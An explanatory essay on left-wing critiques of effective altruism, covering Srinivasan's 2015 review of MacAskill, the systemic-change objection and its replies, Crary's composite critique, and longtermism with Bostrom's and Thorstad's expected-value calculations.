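# The left critique of effective altruism, longtermism and AI-risk philanthropy

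## Effective altruism and Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea that one should use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money or time. The name also refers to the movement that grew around this idea from the late 2000s, partly among philosophers at Oxford and donors and technologists in the United States. Its members pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming, and try to make catastrophes from pandemics or artificial intelligence less likely. Since 2015, socialist, feminist and other left-wing writers have argued, roughly, that the movement treats the symptoms of an unjust economic order, that it suits the rich people who fund it, and that speculation about the far future has distracted it from people alive now. Most of these arguments appear, some in only a sentence or two, in a book review by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan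 in the London Review of Books in September 2015.

### From the drowning child to a movement

The moral argument is much older than the movement. Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while poverty, a cyclone and a civil war were turning at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. He assumes that it is bad when people suffer or die from lack of food, housing or medicine. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For readers who find that too strong, he offers a weaker version, on which we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with the child's death.

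Almost everyone agrees about the pond. Singer's principle is more contentious because it gives no weight to distance or to the number of other people who could help. A Bengali ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child. Singer considers someone who gives £5 and stops, reasoning that if everybody gave £5 there would be enough for the refugees. The reasoning fails because not everybody will give £5, so a larger gift from this person will prevent more suffering. On the strong version of the principle, people should keep giving until a further gift would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it prevented. Singer concludes that what we call charity is a duty. In 1972 he also complained that people had not pressed their parliamentary representatives for more aid or demonstrated in the streets, which is relevant to what his critics later said.

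Toby Ord and William MacAskill turned this argument into an organisation. As graduate students they resolved to give away most of their lifetime earnings, Ord everything above £18,000 a year and MacAskill everything above £20,000. In 2009, with Ord's wife Bernadette Young, they launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income*, 11,207 people have made the promise for life. It is less clear how many keep it. In its strategy for the year, Giving What We Can (2026) reports more than $500 million in donations so far, but says it can see the giving of only about 30 per cent of its pledgers and has some weak evidence that many of the others fall short.

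In 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the number of hours in an average working life. Its early advice that graduates should become bankers and give the money away met with some surprise and disapproval.

By the summer of 2015 part of the movement had turned to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. These risks, above all the risk from artificial intelligence, were a major topic at a three-day conference at Google's headquarters in California. The case for focusing on them rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours dates its ranking of AI as the most pressing problem to 2016 and says it will now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. (AGI is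 artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observed that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruist groups on university campuses. He urged the movement to make the transition to a world with AGI a major focus while continuing its work on global health. However, of the donations that pledgers made through Giving What We Can or reported to it in 2025, 48 per cent went to global health and wellbeing and 14 per cent to reducing catastrophic risks. A criticism of "effective altruism" can therefore be fair to one part of the movement without applying to the other.

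### QALYs, margins and counterfactuals

Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* reviews MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, published in 2015, and carefully explains the book's method before objecting to it. MacAskill compares benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. On the scale he uses, a year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4.

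Suppose a doctor can either give the drugs to a 40-year-old with AIDS or cure a 20-year-old of blindness. The drugs raise the AIDS patient's quality of life by 0.4 for the five years she would have lived anyway (2 QALYs) and give her five more years at 0.9 (4.5 QALYs), for a total of 6.5. If the blind patient lives to 70, the cure raises his quality of life by 0.6 for 50 years, a gain of 30 QALYs. At equal cost, then, curing the blindness does over four times as much good.

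The quality weights in QALYs are less reliable than the multiplication. Dialysis patients rate their own quality of life at 0.56, while people who do not need dialysis estimate it at 0.39. Srinivasan points out that this could mean either that dialysis is less bad than it looks or that patients have forgotten what health was like. Effective altruists add that MacAskill meant QALYs as one measure of one part of welfare, not as a definition of the good.

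MacAskill then thinks at the margin, asking what one more pound or one more doctor would add rather than what the average one does. GiveWell (2021), an American organisation that evaluates charities, illustrates this with an invented example. A charity could spend $1 million on mosquito nets where malaria is worst and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It could spend a further $2 million where malaria is rarer and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the whole $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the charity has its first million pays $8,000. MacAskill uses the same reasoning to estimate that a doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much as an extra doctor in Britain, where other doctors already do most of the life-saving work.

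The next step is to consider the counterfactual, or what would happen if this particular person did not take the job. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives in a 40-year career, but somebody else would probably have taken the post and saved most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year over the same period would donate $2 million. At MacAskill's figure of $3,400 per life saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, that would save around 580 people who would otherwise have died.

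These figures are from 2015. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* now estimates that the same foundation saves a life for $5,500 on average, based on grants from 2022 to 2024, and that GiveWell's other three recommended charities do so for between $3,500 and $4,500. At $5,500 per life, the financier's $2 million would save about 364 people. That is still more than the doctor would save, though by a smaller margin.

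Taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the pay is what effective altruists call earning to give. It has an obvious difficulty, which is that some highly paid jobs do harm. MacAskill used to answer that if a philanthropic banker stayed away another banker would do the same damage, and he compared such a banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis and saved 1,200 Jews. By 2015 he and 80,000 Hours had retreated from this, because there is good economic reason to think that a graduate who goes into banking increases the number of bankers. They now steered people away from the parts of finance that they thought directly harmful and towards hedge-fund trading, consulting and start-ups. (Srinivasan took their online careers quiz, which recommended consulting. When she changed her answers to say she was bad at maths, it recommended politics.)

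### What makes a critique "left"

The economist Tyler Cowen labelled the review left-wing when he linked to it in Marginal Revolution's *Left-wing critique of effective altruism* (2015), adding that he recommended it but did not share its view. A critique counts as "left" here if it locates the fault in capitalism, in unequal power, or in the exclusion of the people whom a decision affects. Objections that effective altruists are cold or ask too much do not qualify on their own, because conservatives can make them too.

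*On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, makes the central argument that donor and recipient live in one world and that the difference in their wealth is partly an effect of domestic and international rules. Changing those rules, it argues, takes collective and political action. In Singer's example, by contrast, nobody dug the pond, and the passer-by did not get rich from it. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) also objects that effective altruists mostly neglect the justice movements that try to change harmful social structures, or dismiss them as ineffective without the means to support that judgment.

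By this test, only the points about capitalism, power and class in Srinivasan's review are a left critique. Her points about demandingness and the personal point of view come from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's argument in the 1970s against utilitarianism, the theory that we ought always to do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Defenders of EA have mostly answered this second group, and keeping the two groups separate helps in judging which of her criticisms still stand.

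### Srinivasan's arguments and the replies

She begins with MacAskill's vocabulary. He presents giving as a bargain, like a sale with 99 per cent off, treats all goods and evils as comparable, prizes efficiency, and assumes that self-interest and morality coincide. Srinivasan considers this the language of global capitalism, and says he misses the irony of addressing inequality in "the proprietary language of the illness". He uses the word "oppression" once in his book and does not discuss trade and finance, debt, imperialism, racial and gender-based subordination or the exploitation of labour. She argues that the movement is in this sense conservative and leaves the world as it is.

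The argument from vocabulary is weak, because a socialist health minister with a fixed budget would also have to compare AIDS drugs with eye surgery, and would probably use something like a QALY. The charge of omission is stronger. Effective altruists answered that some of them had considered working on trade, debt and nationalism, but had concluded that other problems were more neglected or easier to make progress on. They also admitted that MacAskill's book contains none of this reasoning beyond a general framework for choosing causes. A reader could fairly conclude from the book that he had not asked what causes poverty.

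Srinivasan writes that there is "no principled reason" why effective altruists should be friends of capitalism. If revolution would do the most good, they would have to support it, and they could include justice or self-determination in their calculations alongside health. They could even earn to give for radical causes, as Friedrich Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx. But she doubts that their method can assess such causes. To help an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics, MacAskill noted that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become an MP, estimated the resources an average MP controls, and arrived at an expected value of £8 million. Nobody can do that calculation for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, who aims at an unrecognisably different society. Where the figures are this uncertain, Srinivasan argues, effective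 altruists fall back on common sense like everyone else, so they have less to add as problems become more political.

At least one effective altruist who answered her called this last observation a good point but insisted that a smaller contribution could still be substantial. Others used her example against her. In *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander has a character in a dialogue reply that Engels chose his beneficiary brilliantly and that the result was mass murder. Alexander later added a note that he was no longer sure of that half of the post. The review only introduces the larger dispute over whether anyone can weigh political change in this way.

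Srinivasan also worries that calculations about existential risk let people hear what they want to hear. Programmers and technology investors, in her account, learn that computers are the most important humanitarian cause. She mistakenly describes the favoured remedy as more money for AI research. Those concerned about the risk wanted research on safety and were, if anything, wary of speeding up other AI research. They pointed out that the movement's early organisers had started with poverty and that few of them had a background in technology. That answers a charge about the organisers' motives but does little to answer one about the donors'.

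Srinivasan poses a dilemma about how demanding effective altruism is. If effective altruists agree with utilitarians that we must do the most good possible, then going to the cinema or buying a second pair of shoes is probably immoral, and MacAskill should not approve of a "cushy lifestyle". If they hold only that we should try to make things better, then they hold what every decent person already believes.

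Effective altruists replied with a middle position. They ask people to set aside a significant share of their resources, in practice 10 per cent or more, and to do the most good they can with it. This is less than utilitarianism requires, but it is not something every decent person already believes. Most donors give to causes that have touched their lives and never ask what the same money would do elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks they are often right to do so, as her next argument shows, so she can hardly also claim that effective altruists say nothing new. But neither this reply nor Singer's principle gives a reason for stopping at a tenth.

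The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan instead thinks, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, that a moral view isn't wrong just because it asks more than people are used to. He argues that slave drivers also acted in line with what most people believed at the time, and that future generations may judge today's affluent people much as we judge slave drivers. His position is respectable, but he is defending a stricter doctrine than the pledge Giving What We Can asks its members to sign.

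Srinivasan's more serious objection is that utilitarians ask for the wrong things. Someone might have to choose between spending a few hours consoling a bereaved friend and earning some money for an effective charity. A moderate effective altruist would allow them to console the friend, provided they do enough good at other times. Srinivasan thinks this gets the situation wrong, since the reason to stay is that "it's your friend that is in distress", however much good you do elsewhere. She argues that MacAskill wants us to look at our lives from what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, and that nobody acts from that point of view.

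McMahan's first answer is that EA does not depend on utilitarianism, even if many of its adherents are utilitarians. Singer's original argument rested on a common intuition about a child in a pond, and the philosopher Peter Unger later reached a similar conclusion while disclaiming any particular moral theory. This seems right, and it weakens the objection considerably. McMahan's second, more ambitious answer is that if having my own life to lead can release me from saving a stranger, it should equally release me from the duty not to kill her whenever my projects would gain as much from her death. But most people believe that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue, so they can accept the release in one case and refuse it in the other. The answer also doesn't really address Srinivasan's example, because it concerns how much morality can require us to sacrifice, while her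 example concerns the reason for which a friend acts. She is persuasive about that reason, but her point counts against a utilitarian account of friendship, and not much against someone who looks after friends for the ordinary reasons and consults GiveWell about where to send a tenth of their salary.

Her other case is harder to set aside in this way because it concerns the charitable money itself. MacAskill visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury. He hugged the patients and they thanked him. He later decided not to give to the foundation that supports the hospital, reasoning that he could help people more elsewhere and that it was "arbitrary" that he had met these women and not others. Srinivasan replies that it is just as arbitrary who our families and friends are, and that such accidents come to matter once they are part of a life,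 which perhaps even a hug can make them. She also asks whether it isn't equally unfair that the women have a condition too expensive to be worth funding.

The comparison works for families, but it is weak for a single visit, and Srinivasan suggests it without much argument. Any way of spending a limited sum also leaves someone able to complain of unfairness, including women MacAskill never met. He seems to have the stronger argument here. But in the same passage she makes a point unrelated to Williams. She observes that reminding the victims of austerity in rich countries that they are still among the world's richest people hides what "all those trampled by the ruling class everywhere may have in common". The attachment that effective altruists overlook in this case is political solidarity.

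That leads to her last argument, that effective altruists assume everyone else will carry on as usual and then ask what one person can add. In her view, they reason about the individual, "not the community, class or state", so their philosophers need never work out how things got so bad or what a better society would look like.

McMahan accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, and a person can decide only their own actions, given what others will in fact do. He and Unger had said much the same in the 1990s, when Martha Nussbaum objected to Unger's book by imagining a world in which everyone took its advice and Oxfam ruled. McMahan grants that some people should work for institutional change, although he suspects that each of them is less likely to make a difference to the very poor, and he thinks others should help directly.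 He compares those who help directly to a doctor who treats the victims of a war, whom we do not condemn for failing to abolish war. He adds that if the public came to believe that poverty was a matter for classes and states, it would happily leave it to them.

All this defends the doctor well, but it is a weaker defence of a movement that advises thousands of people at once on where their efforts should go. In some collective projects, one person's contribution achieves almost nothing unless many others join. If each person assumes the rest will do nothing, each will stay away, though all of them would prefer the result of joining together. Game theorists study this pattern as the prisoner's dilemma. McMahan does not discuss it, but the effective altruists who went through the review when it appeared did. They thought it was the most worrying of Srinivasan's criticisms for the movement,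 if it was what she meant and if it was true. She does not work the argument out herself, but the replies weaken it less than any other argument in the review.

Srinivasan mentions in a parenthesis that, halfway through MacAskill's book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity he endorses, which gives unconditional cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. She offers this as evidence that his cheerful style works. McMahan, who finds the philosophical critics derisive and suspects them of bad faith, criticizes their habit of revealing in parentheses how much they have given, which he calls moral exhibitionism. This criticism is ungenerous, and at least some effective altruists disagreed with his view of her. They thought the review unusually thoughtful for an outsider's and noted that she had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing it. The donation is consistent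 with her argument, because someone can think it right to send money to a poor family in Kenya and still want to know why the family is poor.

McMahan reports that none of the philosophers' criticisms changed his mind, but that some criticisms from people who study development impressed him, and he names Emily Clough and the economist Angus Deaton. They argue that charities can get in the way of states that might have done the job better. They also argue that aid can keep discontent in a poor country low enough for a dictator to survive, and that by paying for services the government owes its people, it can free the dictator's own revenue for weapons and soldiers. McMahan concludes that effective altruists "certainly must not ignore" such claims. Fieldwork and data can test these claims, and they are about how power works, which Srinivasan had complained that effective altruists make no attempt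 to understand.

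## Systemic change and the limits of measurement

The fear that aid can keep a bad government in power is one instance of a broader complaint, the systemic change objection, which philosophers also call the institutional critique. The philosopher Paul Gomberg made an early version of it against Singer in 2002, before effective altruism had a name. Leiter Reports' *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), a post on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, calls it "the really decisive one" among the criticisms of the movement. Spelled out, it needs four claims:

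1. Institutions, such as property law, trade rules and the meat industry, produce much of the world's poverty and animal suffering.
2. Changing these institutions would do more good than relieving their effects.
3. Effective altruists' methods favour work whose results someone can measure soon. Critics call this measurability bias, meaning a preference for interventions because their effects are easy to measure and not because they are larger.
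4. Relieving the effects draws effort and political pressure away from the causes.

If all four are true, effective altruists misdirect their efforts and may even help sustain a harmful system. Defenders of markets dispute the first claim as it applies to poverty. Freiman (2025) writes in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* that global capitalism has dramatically reduced suffering. But one can make the objection without judging capitalism as a whole. Someone who favors markets can still think that immigration restrictions keep millions of people poor, and many effective altruists do.

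### Snow on who owns the lifebelts

Mathew Snow, then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh, made the objection a moral one in Jacobin's *Against Charity* (2015). He opens with Singer's drowning child and agrees that anyone should wade in, but argues that the example hides the people who own the food, water and medicine that the poor lack, and who sell them only at a profit. Snow applies Singer's principle to these owners in a passage that Truthdig's *Charity Is No Substitute for Revolutionary Activism* reprints. If it is wrong for an ordinary person to value a small sum of money above a stranger's life, he argues, it is wrong for an owner too. Snow also writes in *Against Charity* that capital will let a drowning stranger die unless someone pays it enough. On this view, a "culture of giving" amounts to asking fairly comfortable people to buy necessities from the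 capitalist class on behalf of the poor.

Snow is right that Singer's principle doesn't exempt shareholders. But the owners' wrongdoing doesn't release anyone else, including a reader with $5,000 to spare, from saving the child. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Freiman quotes, thought it "grotesque" to refuse to help poor people on the ground that one deplores the system rather than their poverty.

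Snow therefore also needs Gomberg's premise that relieving poverty through philanthropy and changing the system both require so much that "in doing more of one we do less of the other". *Anti-Capitalist Effective Altruism* (2015), a friendly reply published the same month, accepts this and asks what socialists should do with their time and money instead. Snow's answer goes little further than questioning the economic system and challenging "capitalism's institutionalized taking". Many activities fit that description, and some must work far better than others, so an anti-capitalist who wanted results would have to compare them. The reply adds that being free of malaria makes it easier for people to organise for their own interests.

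### What a bed-net trial leaves out

The epistemic form of the objection is about what effective altruists can know. In a randomised trial of bed nets, researchers give nets to some villages and not to others, then compare malaria rates. Emily Clough pointed out in 2015 that such a trial would be unlikely to detect whether the nets had taken pressure off the government to build an eradication programme that would reach more people.

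Mouser (2023), in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, builds on Clough's example to describe a "firefighter's treadmill", on which donors keep paying for the next measurable rescue and never ask why so many people need rescuing. Mouser partly blames marginal thinking, which makes political transformation look nearly impossible and so favours work within the existing system. Deaths and illnesses are also easier to measure than how well people would live in a much better society, which makes the benefits of changing the system look smaller than they may be. Mouser wants effective altruists to add mutual aid, in which people organise to support one another and press for change, but he does not claim that it beats every charity.

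Timothy Syme goes further, arguing that nobody can estimate which action does the most good without a theory of how society works, including why poor people are poor and what makes collective action succeed. A donor who relies on the bed-net trial assumes that the political side effects are small, which is itself a contested judgment about society. As Mouser notes, Syme concludes that charity "may not be worth doing at all from a purely altruistic perspective". He suspects that private giving does harm partly by reinforcing the norm that what rich people do with their wealth is nobody else's business.

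Effective altruists replied that charity can rely on this norm without strengthening it, and they found it implausible that spending $1 million on nets could do enough damage in this way to outweigh saving some 200 lives. Syme seems right about the general point, because treating an unmeasured effect as zero is still an assumption. But the effect isn't necessarily harmful, since healthier villagers might well challenge their government more.

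MacAskill himself has voiced a similar worry about measurement. His example is Henry Spira, an animal rights activist who campaigned against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History. By a narrow count, the campaign helped about a dozen cats, but it was the animal rights movement's first real victory and built momentum for later campaigns. MacAskill worried that effective altruists had come to feel they must justify every activity by its marginal cost-effectiveness, and so would not count a small symbolic win as a reason to act.

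### Berkey's reply in numbers

If effective altruists have overlooked political effects, they could start counting them. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that no version of the objection is both plausible in itself and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. Effective altruists already have a reason to switch to political work if it would do more good than bed nets, and if it would not, the critics have to explain why anyone should prefer it. Berkey does not say whether political work would do more good, but allows that effective altruists should perhaps be spending most of their time and money on institutional reform.

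Some effective altruists already work on systemic change. Berkey mentions criminal justice reform in the United States, immigration reform, laws on factory farming and the US policy programme of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. EA funders also pay for campaigns to make food companies give up caged hens. These campaigns change an industry's rules without passing a law. One critic puts EA funders' total spending on animal welfare over several years at more than $144 million, including investment in meat substitutes.

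Whether bed nets or a campaign for reform would save more lives can depend on a guess about how much the money raises the campaign's chance of success. Suppose, as an invented example, that it costs $5,000 to save a life with bed nets, so that $1 million saves 200 people. The same $1 million could go to a campaign for a reform that would save 500,000 people if it passed. If the money raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of people saved is 500 (0.001 × 500,000), an average that allows for the likelihood of failure. If it raises the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected number is 50. The campaign matches the nets if the money raises the chance by 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500.

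This gives the critics considerable support. A campaign that will almost certainly make no difference can still be the better use of the money, and a donor who picks nets because they have been tested in trials has not compared the two. Effective altruists can answer that this is the kind of comparison they make, and that it can easily come out against political spending. The result depends entirely on whether a campaign adds 0.1 or 0.01 percentage points, which no study will establish.

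The same arithmetic can be applied to the claim that charity helps a bad system to last. For $1 million of nets to do no good overall, they would have to lower the reform's chance of passing by 0.04 percentage points. For a national programme costing $100 million, the figure would be 4 points, an effect large enough for political scientists to debate. Berkey denies that respect for today's poor could require anyone to choose the reform, because nets protect people who are alive now, whereas reforms take a long time and mostly help others later.

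Freiman places the burden of proof on the radicals. By his account, GiveWell will save over 200,000 lives with $2 billion from more than 125,000 donors. He says we should treat the claim that anti-capitalist politics would have done more with the money as conjecture until someone shows it. This is reasonable to ask of Snow. The invented reform would also do badly at that scale, since a $2 billion campaign would have to raise its chance of passing by 40 percentage points to match GiveWell. But Freiman is asking for evidence that political work rarely produces even when it succeeds. If we always reject unproven options as conjecture, this burden of proof reintroduces measurability bias.

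### When one contribution is not enough

Berkey's reply is about what an individual should do, so it faces the collective problem that McMahan did not address when he answered Srinivasan. Freiman imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while the townspeople build a fence around it. A volunteer can join the fence-builders, who have either more than enough people or far too few, so one more would make no difference, or can work as a lifeguard and save several children. Obviously the volunteer should be a lifeguard. Freiman thinks that joining a revolution is like joining the fence-builders, and that voting usually is too.

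Freiman stipulates that the extra pair of hands makes no difference, but real volunteers don't know this. If the fence would save 500 children and a lifeguard saves five, a volunteer with a 1 per cent chance of being the person whose help completes the fence saves as many children in expectation as a lifeguard. Freiman accepts that effective altruists should do political work wherever it does the most expected good, so the remaining dispute is about how often that happens.

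In *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"*, Antonin Broi points to a related gap. Effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, so they fund the best cause until extra money would do more elsewhere, then move on to the next. A political campaign can have increasing returns, because the first donations achieve little and later ones make it succeed. The philosopher Alexander Dietz describes two donors who can each lift one person out of poverty through GiveDirectly, or together fund an immigration campaign that will enrich millions but fails unless both pay. If each expects the other to choose GiveDirectly, both will choose it and the campaign will get nothing.

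Freiman's answer to this is what economists call a dominant assurance contract. Donors pledge $5,000 each to the campaign, which collects the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If they fall short, every donor gets the $5,000 back with a $200 bonus and can send $5,200 to GiveDirectly, so donors don't need to trust one another. The contract is ingenious, but it assumes that the cost of winning is known in advance, and for political campaigns it seldom is. A foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year hardly needs such a contract, since it can fund a whole campaign by itself. The collective problem is therefore a better excuse for small donors than for large ones.

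Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism*, a socialist essay, grants Berkey's point about principles but attacks the movement's conduct. *Doing Good Better* ends by advising readers to give regularly, write down a plan, join the effective altruism community, and tell other people about it. Neither that book nor Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* mentions organising drives such as Fight for 15, the American campaign for a higher minimum wage. The essay adds that a tax on Wall Street would move far more money than donations from a few conscientious bankers. That is surely true once the tax exists, but effective altruists would ask how much one reader could do to bring it about, and the essay doesn't estimate this.

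### Crary's composite critique

Alice Crary doesn't think effective altruists can solve the problem by adding politics to their calculations. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she agrees that the movement's defenders have partly answered the institutional critique. She then combines that critique with an argument about moral knowledge and calls the result the composite critique.

Crary draws her argument about moral knowledge from a group of women who worked in philosophy at Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. On this view, values are real features of situations, but a neutral observer misses them because recognising them takes the right sensitivity. She thinks this holds for social facts in general. For example, someone with no sense of what workers are owed will not see exploitation in a factory's pay records.

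Crary argues that effective altruists, by trying to take Sidgwick's point of view of the universe, give up the capacities needed to describe a society, let alone to assess attempts to change it. In her view, they concentrate on simple interventions because their picture of morality looks plausible only in those cases. She also follows Foot in treating other people's welfare as one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what they are owed. If that is right, there is no single scale outside morality for measuring the "most good".

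Crary's argument goes deeper than Snow's or Syme's, and an effective altruist cannot answer it by correcting a calculation. But it proves less than she wants. Someone who sees exploitation clearly still has to decide between a strike fund and a legal campaign, and will want to know what each is likely to achieve. Crary makes such forecasts herself when she allows that better conditions on factory farms would lessen many animals' pain and might either hasten the industry's end or help it survive. Evidence bears on these causal claims, even if it takes moral perception to see why they matter. Her argument is more convincing about the choice of what to measure, since an outside assessor may have no category for a harm that people inside an institution know well.

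Crary's main evidence concerns Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities on effective altruist principles. Nine groups received one of its two highest ratings for 2019. By her count, at least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those worked mainly to improve welfare within industrial farming. The other two, the Good Food Institute and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, aimed more at structural change. She lists groups that such evaluators tend to overlook, including animal sanctuaries, activists in the Global South who resist the spread of factory farms, and vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of the United States that work through churches, markets and fairs.

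Ease of measurement aside, there is an obvious reason to emphasize farmed animals. People kill 3,400 of them for every dog or cat that shelters put down, yet donors spend comparatively little on farmed animals. The emphasis on welfare reform fits Crary's diagnosis better, because the evaluator said on its website that it had more confidence in estimates of short-term welfare gains than in estimates of long-term systemic change. But that difference in confidence biases the evaluator only if it fails to allow for the chance that the less certain option is much better, and we can't tell from the list of winners whether it did.

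### The 2023 anthology

Crary, Lori Gruen and Carol J. Adams then edited *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of essays by scholars and activists. The editors argue that effective altruists' answers to the question of how to do the most good support some of the social structures that cause suffering, and so undermine that goal. In her foreword, Srinivasan praises liberation movements for their "radical political imagination". *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a largely sympathetic piece, connects the phrase with a weakness in expected-value reasoning. People have to think of possible futures before they can assign probabilities to them, and a movement whose members have similar outlooks will probably think of similar futures.

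The most useful chapters are about particular places. Brenda Sanders writes about vegan advocacy in Black American communities and Simone de Lima about Brazil. Both observe that campaigns for meat substitutes do little where people can't afford the products or buy them nearby. A chapter by Andrew deCoriolis and colleagues looks at campaigns for cage-free eggs in India, where some hens still roam freely in the traditional way. Urban consumers who hear about cage-free eggs from animal charities may think they are the humane choice, although the eggs come from factory farms and are only slightly better than the standard kind. This is a claim about effectiveness that researchers could check, and even a hostile effective altruist reviewer thought it worth knowing.

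Other chapters are harder to assess. In his review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Daniel Weltman observes that Sanders never makes clear how effective she thinks her own work is, so a reader can't tell whether she rejects the effective altruists' standard or thinks she meets it. Eleven of the book's seventeen chapters concern animal ethics, and by Weltman's account none discusses the movement's work for people alive today. He considers many of the objections important but finds that the contributors who raise them barely engage with what effective altruists have written.

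Effective altruists made the harsher complaint that the book makes no serious attempt to weigh the harms it describes against the gains. Many of those harms fall on activists who lose out on grants, while the grants are meant to benefit animals. One contributor observes that consumption of animal products kept rising while EA funders spent their $144 million, and concludes that the movement fails to save animals. But consumption might have risen faster without the money, and cage-free campaigns aim to improve hens' lives rather than reduce the number of eggs.

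Some contributors would answer that care for a particular creature shouldn't be measured at all. Krista Hiddema defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion animal. At $5,000 a life, the same money would save 120 people. A person can believe that Esther's carers acted well, but the trade-off exists even if nobody considers it, and a book about the harm done by other people's priorities ought to discuss it.

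*Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* argues that the choice between reform and revolution depends on their probabilities of success, and that reformers and revolutionaries can both hold reasonable estimates on present evidence. It suggests that effective altruists study the communes and other small-scale alternatives that radicals have built, which offer limited but real information about how a different society might work. It also notes that effective altruists already accept long odds when they try to protect the far future. Berkey had made the same comparison, arguing that effective altruists who fund work against human extinction despite a tiny chance of success should also be open to political efforts that are unlikely to succeed. But he saw no principled basis for critics to rank institutional reform above both bed nets and preventing extinction.

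## Longtermism and the charge that it sacrifices the present

Effective altruists who work against human extinction accept long odds because so many people could live if humanity survives. This reasoning underlies longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, on the strong version, the most important one. Its left-wing critics think it makes almost any suffering today look small. The argument has four premises:

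1. The future may hold vastly more people than are alive now.
2. Those people count as much as we do.
3. What we do now can affect whether they exist and how well they live.
4. Under uncertainty, we should do whatever has the highest expected value.

The first premise does not depend on speculative technology. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people would still be born if the population held steady for ten million years and people lived to 100. Some longtermists reach far larger numbers by including space settlements and conscious minds run on computers.

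Almost everyone accepts the second premise if it means only that we mustn't bury nuclear waste where it will poison people in 500 years. But to count extinction as the loss of trillions of lives, one must also believe that it is bad if people who would have had good lives never exist. Many people instead have what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that we should make people happy but that adding happy people does not in itself improve the world. In the New Statesman, the philosopher Émile P. Torres objects that longtermists move from claiming that future people could exist to claiming that they should. Torres quotes MacAskill's view that, if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is "twice as good".

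Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends longtermism in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021) with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If a nuclear war kills 99 per cent of humanity, the survivors may rebuild, and the world may be full of people again in a few thousand years. If it kills everyone, nobody will hear music or laugh at a joke again. Losing the last 1 per cent does seem to make a special difference. However, longtermist calculations usually also depend on the claim that extinction is a thousand times worse if a thousand times as many descendants were possible, and a person can share Parfit's intuition without believing that.

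### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known calculations come from Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he starts with a conservative figure of 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives, which excludes space settlement and software minds. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

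His second calculation, which Srinivasan reported in her review, includes software minds and starts from 10⁵² lives. He supposes that this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right and that we can lower the risk by just a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's text gives the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs produce a number ten billion times larger than this figure, which is the one readers usually quote, though his sentence is still true as a minimum. Torres also made a mistake, describing 10⁵⁴ as a number of conscious beings. In Bostrom's paper it is a number of years of life, equal to 10⁵² lives of about a century each.

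Neither slip changes anyone's conclusion, which is a reason to distrust the calculation. If an answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without affecting what we ought to do, almost nothing about the inputs matters except that they are enormous.

People who aren't on the left can doubt these figures too. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risks, partly by neglecting the dangers that would remain after humanity survived the present one. In an invented example, humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century. If it survives this century, it can expect about five more (1 ÷ 0.2). At ten billion lives a century, that makes 50 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶, so reducing extinction risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point saves an expected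 500 lives instead of 100 million.

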